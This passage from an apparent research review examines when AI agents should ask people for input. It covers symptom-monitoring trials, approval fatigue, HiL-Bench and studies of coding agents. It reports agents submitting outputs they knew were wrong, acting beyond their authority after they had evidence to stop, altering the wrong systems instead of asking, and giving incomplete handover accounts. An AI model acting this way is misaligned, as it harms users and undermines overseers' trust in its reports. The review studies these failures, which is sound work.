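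Economists and statisticians have long studied the same trade-off in factories, where a machine can drift out of adjustment and every inspection costs money. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) analyses the best fixed interval for sampling such a process. In its numerical example, the best interval gets longer as samples become more expensive, as in the rule above. If the only available interval is much too short or too long, the factory is better off not starting the process.

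Other models do not use a fixed interval. In *Disorder Detection with Costly Observations* (2020), an observer is penalized for each look at a process, and decides after each one when to look next and when to declare that something has changed. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds that evenly spaced inspections are best when information fades at the same rate throughout a process, and that uneven spacing is best otherwise. The widow's circumstances would probably change faster in the weeks after a hospital stay. If they changed every 10 days instead of every 40, the planner would ring every 2 days under the simple rule until she had settled.

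### Evidence from cancer care

Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017), in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, compared regularly asking patients about symptoms with waiting for them to speak up. They followed 766 patients who were starting chemotherapy for metastatic cancer at one New York hospital. Patients in the usual-care group discussed symptoms at their appointments and could telephone in between. The others also used a website to report on 12 common symptoms at and between visits, and a weekly email prompted them to do so. If a patient reported a severe or worsening symptom, a nurse received an alert. This system combined a schedule for asking patients with a trigger for contacting a nurse.

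Median survival was 31.2 months in the group that reported symptoms and 26.0 months under usual care. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 17% lower in the reporting group (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%). Nurses acted on 77% of alerts, for example by changing a drug dose, and patients in the reporting group stayed on chemotherapy for 1.9 months longer on average. Either the nurses' actions or the longer chemotherapy could explain the benefit. But Basch and colleagues designed the trial to measure quality of life and only later decided to analyse survival.

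A larger trial did not confirm the survival result. In *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025) assigned 52 oncology practices to either weekly symptom surveys with alerts or usual care, with survival as the primary outcome. *Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring Aids Cancer Treatment Outcomes* (Solomon, 2025) reports that survival among the 1,191 patients did not differ between the groups, but those who filled in the surveys went longer before their first emergency visit. Regular questions do seem to reveal problems earlier, but it is uncertain whether that lengthens lives.

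Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, show how much work such a system creates. Their trial covered 909 women at 52 German centres. One group answered 51 to 57 questions every week, and a marked decline prompted a call from a nurse or doctor, normally within 48 hours. About one assessment in eight raised an alert, and nearly half of the resulting contacts needed no intervention. After six months, the weekly group reported less fatigue than the comparison group. The difference was 5.4 points, and 3.3 counts as clinically important. However, the weekly group had already reported less fatigue in its first answers, which the women gave after randomisation. The analysis adjusted for this, but Karsten and colleagues still advise caution.

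Nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea raised relatively few alerts. Karsten and colleagues suggest that these symptoms may have come and gone between weekly questionnaires, when patients had no way to report them. A button for reporting symptoms at any time would have captured some of them.

These systems were electronic questionnaires, not AI. They raised alerts according to fixed rules, and clinicians decided what to do about each alert. Their results support asking regularly, but are not evidence that an AI system can choose good moments to ask or interpret free conversation correctly.

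The first trials of AI check-ins provide little evidence about timing. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, covers 16 studies of conversational or adaptive AI, 15 of which had results that leaned positive. In the most relevant one, a randomised trial by Piette and colleagues, an AI system used patients' repeated feedback to adjust the intensity and type of their next contact in a course of therapy for pain. The programme did no worse than standard telephone therapy and took much less of the therapists' time, but the trial compared two whole programmes, so its result cannot be credited to better-timed contacts alone. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial that tested whether AI calls to heart patients after they left hospital were feasible. The system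 in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* is closer to the home-care planner because it rings older adults repeatedly, but that study is observational.

### Whether people keep answering

The interval rule treats every question as equally burdensome. But if frequent questions make people stop answering, or answer without thinking, each question also makes later ones less useful. Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, provides some evidence on whether frequent questions make people stop answering. Researchers using this method send short surveys to people's phones, often several times a day, to record what they are doing and feeling.

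*Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults* describes one of the more demanding schedules, in which 626 adults in four European countries received an average of 11.5 surveys a day for nine days. They answered 63% on average. Some surveys arrived at random times, and others when an activity tracker detected 20 minutes of sitting or 5 minutes of walking or running. The odds of an answer were 21% lower for random surveys than for triggered ones, and 23% lower at weekends than on weekdays.

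People do not always tire quickly of answering repeated prompts. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* pooled 23 studies and found an average response rate of 79%, with no robust difference by how often or for how long researchers asked. But rates varied so much between studies that a new study's rate could be expected to fall anywhere from 49% to 93%. In *Feasibility and validity of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, heart patients answered 79% of 35 prompts in a week and did not miss more prompts as the week went on. In a longer study of people who use opioids, replies to morning prompts fell from 95% in the second week to 77% in the third, but only nine people took part.

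These figures come from people who had agreed to answer questions. The heart study drew its participants from a larger project that fewer than half of those eligible joined. A town that calls every resident should expect a lower response rate. It should also be careful in interpreting unanswered calls, since a widow who stops picking up may be tired of the calls or may have fallen.

Whether answers can lead to action may affect response rates as much as how often the questions are asked. In the German breast cancer trial, patients who received weekly questionnaires returned about 90% of them at six and twelve months, while patients in the control group, who received one only every three months, returned about 74%. Only the weekly group's answers could lead to a call from a nurse. The trial cannot separate the effect of these possible calls from the effect of routine, but its results are evidence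 against the idea that more questions always lead to fewer answers.

### One person, several agents

A call every few days may be a light load for the widow. But if a dozen agents, each planning for a different resident, bring their questions to the coordinator in the town's care office, the other questions have to wait while she answers one.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation. Each agent has a task that it cannot finish without one missing fact. In each period it can search its records for the fact or do work that does not depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits, and it withdraws the question if a search finds the fact first. The person is available in each period with a fixed probability and answers at most one question at a time. The model adds a penalty for each period a task remains unfinished,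 and separate penalties for searches, questions and answers.

Wang and colleagues show that having other work is sometimes a reason for an agent to ask a person sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent works, whereas a search would interrupt the work. In one setting, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. They conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's attention.

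Wang and colleagues prove that no priority score based only on a question's own task, such as its urgency, is always optimal for deciding which question in the queue to answer first. Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available. One search is enough to show whether the records contain the fact.

| Task | Cost of each period's delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
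|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose only A and B are waiting. If the person answers A first, B searches in the meantime and has a 90% chance of needing another period, for an expected loss from delay of 0.9. If she answers B first, A has a 25% chance of needing another period, for an expected loss of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so she should answer A first.

If we add C, which only she can resolve, she should answer B first instead of A. If she answers A first, C waits one period for certain and probably a second while she answers B, so the expected delay cost for B and C together is 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85. If she answers B first, A's search will probably succeed and leave her free for C, so the expected delay cost is 1 + 0.625 = 1.625. The small fees for questions and answers do not change the best choice with or without C. A score would therefore have to reverse its ranking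 of A and B when C is added, even though neither has changed.

An exact solution has to consider all the tasks together, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The Pairwise Coordination Policy, which Wang and colleagues propose, looks at tasks two at a time. It first calculates *V*ᵢ, the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a person to itself, and then *V*ᵢⱼ, the lowest expected cost of each pair if the two shared one person. The difference is the price of sharing her attention:

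Δᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ.

For example, if the coordinator is available half the time and two agents with delay costs of 4 and 1 can do nothing but wait for her, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average, so the pair has an extra cost of 2. The policy estimates the future cost of the whole set of tasks by adding the cost of each task on its own to the extra cost of each pair. In each period it picks the combination of searching, working, asking and answering with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. It then observes what happened and repeats the calculation.

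This method is optimal when at most two tasks still lack their fact. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, for which they could calculate the optimum. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of having each agent search once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

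Most of that saving comes from planning well for each agent separately rather than from coordination. A version that does only this and ignores the queue came within 1.24% of the optimum on average, so the pair prices saved only about 1% in these small cases. They matter more as the queue grows, and with 48 tasks they saved 12% over that version. The prices also depend on a good estimate of the person's availability. When that estimate was too low, the version without prices did better.

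In a further test, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol chose suppliers for a purchasing manager whose answers were scripted. Coordination made a clear difference only when the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive. In that setting, it saved an average of 11% compared with the version without prices, but there were only ten cases and the saving varied widely among them. The coordination model assumes that every answer is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that the person answers just as carefully after dozens of questions.

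### When approval becomes automatic

An approval prompt is a triggered check-in in which an AI agent stops before an action and waits for someone to allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that use such prompts. People tend to stop reading the prompts and simply agree, which is called approval fatigue.

If 49 requests in 50 are harmless, someone who approves everything without reading is right 98% of the time and saves a lot of effort, so the habit is easy to understand. But the prompts then protect nobody, because the harmful requests are approved too. In the off-switch example, waiting for the widow's decision was valuable only because she blocked the bad changes. If she agrees to everything, asking her takes up her time and gains nothing.

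Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the longer plans it submits. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. To test for carelessness directly, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, the size of the fall within a session is consistent with fatigue.

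Fatigue can also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear what it would do to the files. Since people report incidents mainly when something has gone wrong, these counts do not show how often either practice causes harm.

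One remedy is to ask less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The gate depends on sorting actions correctly, and users may not be the right people to do it. In the initial sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those in the human-in-the-loop condition, although only 16 people had written rules. Participants also approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that a prompt showed them, depending on the condition.

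Better prompts help too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24% when the prompt explained what the action would lead to. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to 86%. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 33%, so most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. This suggests asking the widow "If we change your rota, nobody will come on Sundays. Is that all right?" instead of "Do you approve the new rota?"

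A system that learns from approvals can make the problem worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If the widow said yes fifty times because she had stopped paying attention, and the planner took this to mean she was happy for it to decide alone, it would stop asking her. Occasionally asking a question to which the right answer is no would help the planner tell whether she was still paying attention.

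## Asking in the middle of a task

In an approval prompt, an agent asks a person to judge an action it has already chosen. An agent may also stop because it cannot tell which action to choose, in which case it needs information rather than permission. Most of the evidence on these requests for information comes from coding agents, which read a company's files, run commands and edit software, sometimes for hours at a time.

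Developers usually let these agents ask questions through a tool, which the model calls as it would call a search or run a program. The harness, which is the software around the model, then pauses the work and shows the user the question, often with a few options. It passes the reply back to the model, which continues from where it stopped. Anthropic's Claude Code has such a tool, called AskUserQuestion.

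An agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss many of the gaps. Suppose the home-care planner is an hour into drawing up the winter rota when it finds that one file limits a carer to 30 hours a week and another allows her 36. The planner had to open both files to discover this conflict, and only the coordinator can say which limit is right.

### HiL-Bench

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) call this skill selective escalation. An agent that has it asks a person about the gaps it cannot close by itself, and only about those. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, and released HiL-Bench in April 2026 to measure the skill.

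The benchmark has 300 tasks. Half are software problems from real code repositories, and the other half require the agent to write a database query in SQL to answer a question in ordinary English. Human annotators altered each task so that it had three to five gaps, 1,131 in all. Of these gaps, 42% are missing information, as in a request for a count of "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California where the schools named are in the south.

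Every gap had to be realistic and essential to the task, and the answer had to be impossible to guess or look up. The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. Automated checks then kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking and that at least one model passed nearly 90% of the time when given all the answers.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". A broad question gets no answer, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one. These rules make the scores repeatable, but a helpful colleague would be less strict and might reply to a vague question by asking which part was unclear.

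To test whether the gaps emerge during the work, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the question tool but no access to the databases. It asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the request.

The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two proportions:

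precision = questions that target a gap / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved by asking / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%, while a simple average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything.

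Unlike the value of information, Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight. Equal weighting suits a benchmark in which the agent needs every answer in order to pass, but it would suit the home-care planner less well, because a question about the widow's latex allergy would count no more than one about her tea.

The table gives the main results. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

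| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
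| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These numbers come from the paper's main results table, which differs slightly from its text and summary figure. In the text, for example, the best scores with the question tool are 38% for SQL and 12% for software.

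According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agents failed even though they had been told that a knowledgeable colleague was available and that they should ask about anything they could not resolve themselves.

The pass rates make the asking look worse than it was, because missing one gap is enough to fail. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to what Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on SQL. Much of the fall from 90.7% to 39.3% could therefore come from requiring an agent that asks moderately well to ask about all four gaps.

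### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues had another language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on false assumptions without detecting that anything was missing. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship, but it dropped the word "mentorship" without saying so and searched for any badge. The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task. An average task had nearly four gaps, so the models would have missed most of them even if every question had been a good one.

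Claude Opus 4.6 noticed problems more often but did not always act on them. The sorting model classified 20 of Claude's failed SQL runs without the question tool as "alignment" failures, meaning that Claude pursued the wrong goal or invented something. In nine of the 20, Claude had clear evidence that its output was wrong and submitted it anyway. With the tool, it did so in eight of 20. Claude also explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the other models, and often never ran the query it needed.

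Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL tasks, 6.6 per task, but nearly two-thirds of them missed. The question tool changed how it failed. Without the tool, 56% of its failures in using other tools came from never taking the decisive step. With it, that share fell to 18%, and in the rest Gemini acted but got the details wrong. Gemini had only 17 such failures with the question tool, so the exact percentages mean little. On software tasks, the tool did not have this effect.

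Later models do much better. In May 2026, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still put the best pass rate with the question tool at around 30%. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. These appear to be pass rates over both types of task. The best model in the original table, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored 24% on that measure. An agent can hardly ever pass without resolving every gap, so the new leaders must find most of them. However, a pass rate does not show how many useless questions they ask. Scale AI has also published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers may have trained models on them or on similar ones.

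### Guessing at vague instructions

HiL-Bench shows that agents often fail to ask questions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, examined what agents do to a working system instead of asking. Their 69 tasks come from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, and include deleting an old branch of code and restarting a service. They based each task on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a tool.

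Each task came with 32 versions of the instruction, 2,208 in total. The system and the correct action stayed the same, while the wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. Five combinations of model and harness carried out the instructions with approval prompts switched off. A program compared the system before and after each run.

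In 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Counting only the runs in which it acted, the range was 56% to 68%. Vagueness about the object reduced safety the most. The share of safe actions fell from 68% when the instruction named the object exactly to 9% with the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action itself lowered the share from 51% to 29%.

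Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Under the ask-or-act rule, a larger possible loss raises the value of asking, so an agent that weighed the consequences should have stopped noticeably more often when a mistake would spread. This is a weaker test than the other two because Ji and colleagues varied the possible damage only through the wording and at only two levels.

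How often an agent asked depended on both its model and its harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in the OpenCode harness and 45% in Claude Code, whereas DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not isolate the cause.

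Agents asked more often as the object became vaguer. They did not ask steadily more as the action became vaguer, and they asked hardly more when the stakes rose. The researchers' explanation is that when the object is unclear, it is obvious what to ask. If the planner is told to "cancel her old visit" and finds three, it can ask which one, but "sort out her mornings" gives it no such list.

Most of these models were small, and newer ones may guess less. Ji and colleagues also counted asking a question only as a way of not acting, so their study does not show whether the agents would have used the answers well.

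### Persisting when only a person can help

An agent can also know exactly what it needs and still fail to ask for it. If the booking system rejects the planner's login because the town's licence has lapsed, retrying won't help, and the planner should tell the coordinator. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents behave in this situation.

Chen and colleagues took 102 solvable software repairs and introduced twelve kinds of fault into the environment. Only a person could fix some of the faults, such as source files that the agent had no permission to edit. Others prevented testing but left the repair possible, or cleared up if the agent tried again. In one, the bug was already gone. For each lasting fault, the researchers defined in advance what an agent had to see to have enough evidence. For locked files, it had to have an edit refused and then check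 who owned the files. A program marked the step at which each run reached that point, which let the researchers distinguish reasonable effort from stubbornness.

Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each with a limit of 80 steps. When only a person could fix the fault, the agents gathered enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until they hit a limit. In 3.9% of runs, the agent tried something it had no authority to do, always after it had enough evidence to stop.

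Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that hit a limit fell from 34% to 6.7%, later tool calls fell to 17.5, and unauthorised attempts fell to 0.7%. The agents could already stop and report that their work was unverified, so that option alone does not explain the improvement. It could have come from the tool, the instructions or both.

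Models differed widely in how they responded. Without the tool, Kimi K2.5 hit the limit in most of its runs, and the tool cut that share by 73 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B usually stopped early and declared its work unverified, and it handed over in only 20% of the runs where it should have. The researchers wrote a monitor for it that detected patterns of failure and reminded the model to review what it could still do. With the monitor, handovers rose from 16% to 43% on a separate set of tasks. When a script fixed the fault after each handover, completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

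Making handovers easier also led to some that came too soon. In ten runs, the model gave up on a fault that would have cleared after another attempt. Nine of those runs were from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on such faults fell from 70% to 64%.

A handover also has to give the person receiving it enough information to act on. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated 3,149 of the agents' reports and judged that 74% did. Nearly all explained the fault and the help the agent needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra had written some of the reports itself and gave those the highest ratings, although it did not see which model wrote each one. The comparison between models is therefore less reliable than the finding about incomplete accounts.

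### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training gives a coding agent little reason to ask. If the reward depends only on the finished task, the agent gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a good question. Training a model to ask means rewarding questions based on their results, but having real people answer the many thousands of questions this takes would be slow and expensive, so researchers use simulated users.

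*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) traces how these methods developed. In STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024), a model holds conversations with a simulated user, and training favours the conversations that make a reference answer most likely. The reference answer comes from a model with fuller information. Zhang and Choi's 2025 method looks ahead from a single ambiguous request by simulating users who mean different things by it. It prefers the clarifying question whose answer best helps the assistant work out what each user meant. Later methods reward whole simulated conversations for a combination of good results, efficiency and engagement.

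Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on their own benchmark. Ask-F1 is scored only at the end of a task, so it gives the model little indication of which questions helped. They replaced it with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it found.

These numbers imply a value for the person's time. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap exceeds 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. The agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would score 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, less than the 0 it would get for asking nothing. A developer who thought interruptions more harmful could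 raise the penalty for a miss.

Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 others. Its recall, precision and pass rate all improved. Training only on SQL tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to notice what it cannot resolve. But both sets of tasks use the same annotation rules and simulated human, so the model may partly have learned what that human would answer.

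In an October 2026 paper, Pranav M R and colleagues studied what to ask when a user will answer only a few questions. They split very detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between one and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short image request. The assistant questioned a simulated user that had the full description but answered only what it was asked. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details that this description included.

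The assistant held 32 conversations for each request, and training strengthened its behaviour in those that scored above the average. Details that it could guess from the request in any of them raise all the scores equally, so they don't lift one conversation above the others. The training therefore mainly rewards questions that uncover something new.

When allowed one question per hidden detail, the untrained assistant, Qwen3-8B, recovered 28% of the details and the trained one recovered 78%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training also made the questions at least 22 words longer on average, so each one probably took more effort to read.

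The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask its most valuable questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones. It recovered 66% of the details, and the other version recovered 69%.

The trained assistants were worse at deciding when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they usually asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number. Their training had always fixed the number of questions, so it had never rewarded them for stopping at the right time.

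Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained version on 76 people in 456 sessions. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered up to 15 questions. With the trained assistant, their images matched the photographs better, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. This is stronger evidence than simulated users can provide. But the assistant asked a question at every turn and left participants to decide when to stop, so the study tested how well it chose questions, but not how well it decided whether to ask.

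### How often agents ask in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looks at real use of Claude Code. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks, according to Anthropic's summary, which CFA UK reposted.

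Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. The table lists the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
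| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access it did not have | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

As users gained experience, they more often let Claude run without approving individual actions, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The same pattern could arise if experienced users attempt harder tasks, since interruptions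 also become more common as tasks get more complex. The data also predate Anthropic's decision to make automatic approval the default, so they describe users who had chosen to turn it on.

A count of questions does not show how many an agent should have asked, so these findings are compatible with HiL-Bench's. On HiL-Bench's software tasks, another Claude model, Opus 4.6, asked the most questions of the four models, 4.7 per task, but found only 35% of the gaps because three-quarters of its questions missed them. Anthropic's data contain no list of gaps to compare with Claude's questions, so if Claude guesses wrongly and the user doesn't notice, the session looks like one in which it had nothing to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

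Claude can stop more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely, since even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in eleven. Claude most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which is a decision it has already noticed, whereas HiL-Bench mostly tests whether an agent notices that there is something to decide.

Failing to ask also matters less in ordinary use than on HiL-Bench. The typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, after which the user can look at the result and correct it. As REVOIR's treatment of corrections showed, an agent has less reason to ask first when the user can easily correct a mistake. HiL-Bench doesn't allow such corrections, and all its tasks require several questions, whereas many everyday requests require none. An agent could therefore ask a reasonable amount in ordinary use and still do badly on HiL-Bench.

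Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code suggest that it asked too few questions. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context that Claude lacked or corrected a mistake, and a timely question might have prevented some of these interruptions. Anthropic could estimate how many by sampling finished tasks and asking users which of Claude's assumptions had been wrong.

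## Drawing out what one person values

HiL-Bench can mark an agent's questions as useful or useless because its annotators stored an answer for every piece of missing information. Nobody has recorded how much safety the widow would give up for her independence, and she may not have an answer ready. Elicitation means drawing out a person's preferences or values through questions, choices or conversation. The format affects what the widow says and what the planner can do with her answer.

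### Six formats

The table applies six formats to the planning of her mornings.

| Format and example | What she does | What the planner learns | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction: "Describe how you want your mornings arranged." | Writes a description without help | Whatever she thinks of and can put into words | She leaves out what she takes for granted or has never considered |
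| Open question: "What makes a morning go well for you?" | Answers in her own words | Broad concerns, including some the planner had not thought of | The answer may be too vague to settle a particular case |
| Yes-or-no question: "Do you mind who comes?" | Says yes or no | One general preference | It hides how much she minds, and the planner has to know what to ask about |
| Choice between cases: "Your usual carer at eleven, or a new one at eight?" | Picks one | How she trades one thing off against another | Several different reasons could explain the same choice |
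| Edge case made up by a model: "Your carer is ill and the only replacement is a man you have never met. Should he come?" | Judges an imaginary case | Where a general preference stops applying | She may decide differently when it really happens |
| Reflective dialogue: "You seem to care most about who comes. Does the hour matter too?" | Judges cases, gives reasons and responds to suggestions | Her reasons, and whether she revises them | It takes longer, and the suggestions may influence her |

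The formats differ in who has to think of what matters. A written instruction leaves this to the widow, and a yes-or-no question leaves it to the planner. A planner can also combine formats. An open question might reveal that she cares who comes, and a few choices could then show how long she would wait for someone she knows.

### GATE

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes questions for a person, basing each one on their previous answers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* because people who write a prompt have to foresee every awkward case themselves. For example, someone who writes that they like articles about tennis might follow professional tennis or want to improve their own serve.

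The researchers tested three types of question, all written by GPT-4. The first asked the person to judge a made-up case, such as an article about fusion cuisine. The second asked for a yes or no, for example on whether the person enjoyed reading about health and wellness. The third was open-ended, such as a question about the person's hobbies and why they liked them. In early trials the researchers also allowed free conversation, but the model repeated itself or strayed from the task.

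The tests covered three domains. In the first, GPT-4 had to predict which of 16 online articles a person would like. In the second, it had to predict whether the person would find it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in 28 situations, such as when the thief was hungry or was taking back bread that someone had stolen from him. In the third, it had to predict which of 54 email addresses the person would consider well formed. The email test concerns beliefs rather than values, since a published standard defines which addresses are valid.

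Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes with one method and then judged every test case in their domain. GPT-4 read what the person had said or written and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to their actual answer, so an estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues calculated how much the average score had improved after each minute, compared with GPT-4's estimates without any information about the person. They then measured the area under the curve of improvement over time, so if two methods ended equally accurate, the one that improved sooner scored higher.

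Open questions worked better than written prompts for articles and email addresses. For articles, they also worked better than having people label existing examples, a method the researchers tried only in that domain. In the moral domain, open questions matched written prompts, perhaps because one sentence, such as "only to avoid starving", settles many of the 28 cases. But each method had only 20 to 30 participants per domain, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and they found yes-or-no questions and made-up cases easier.

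### Stating or showing

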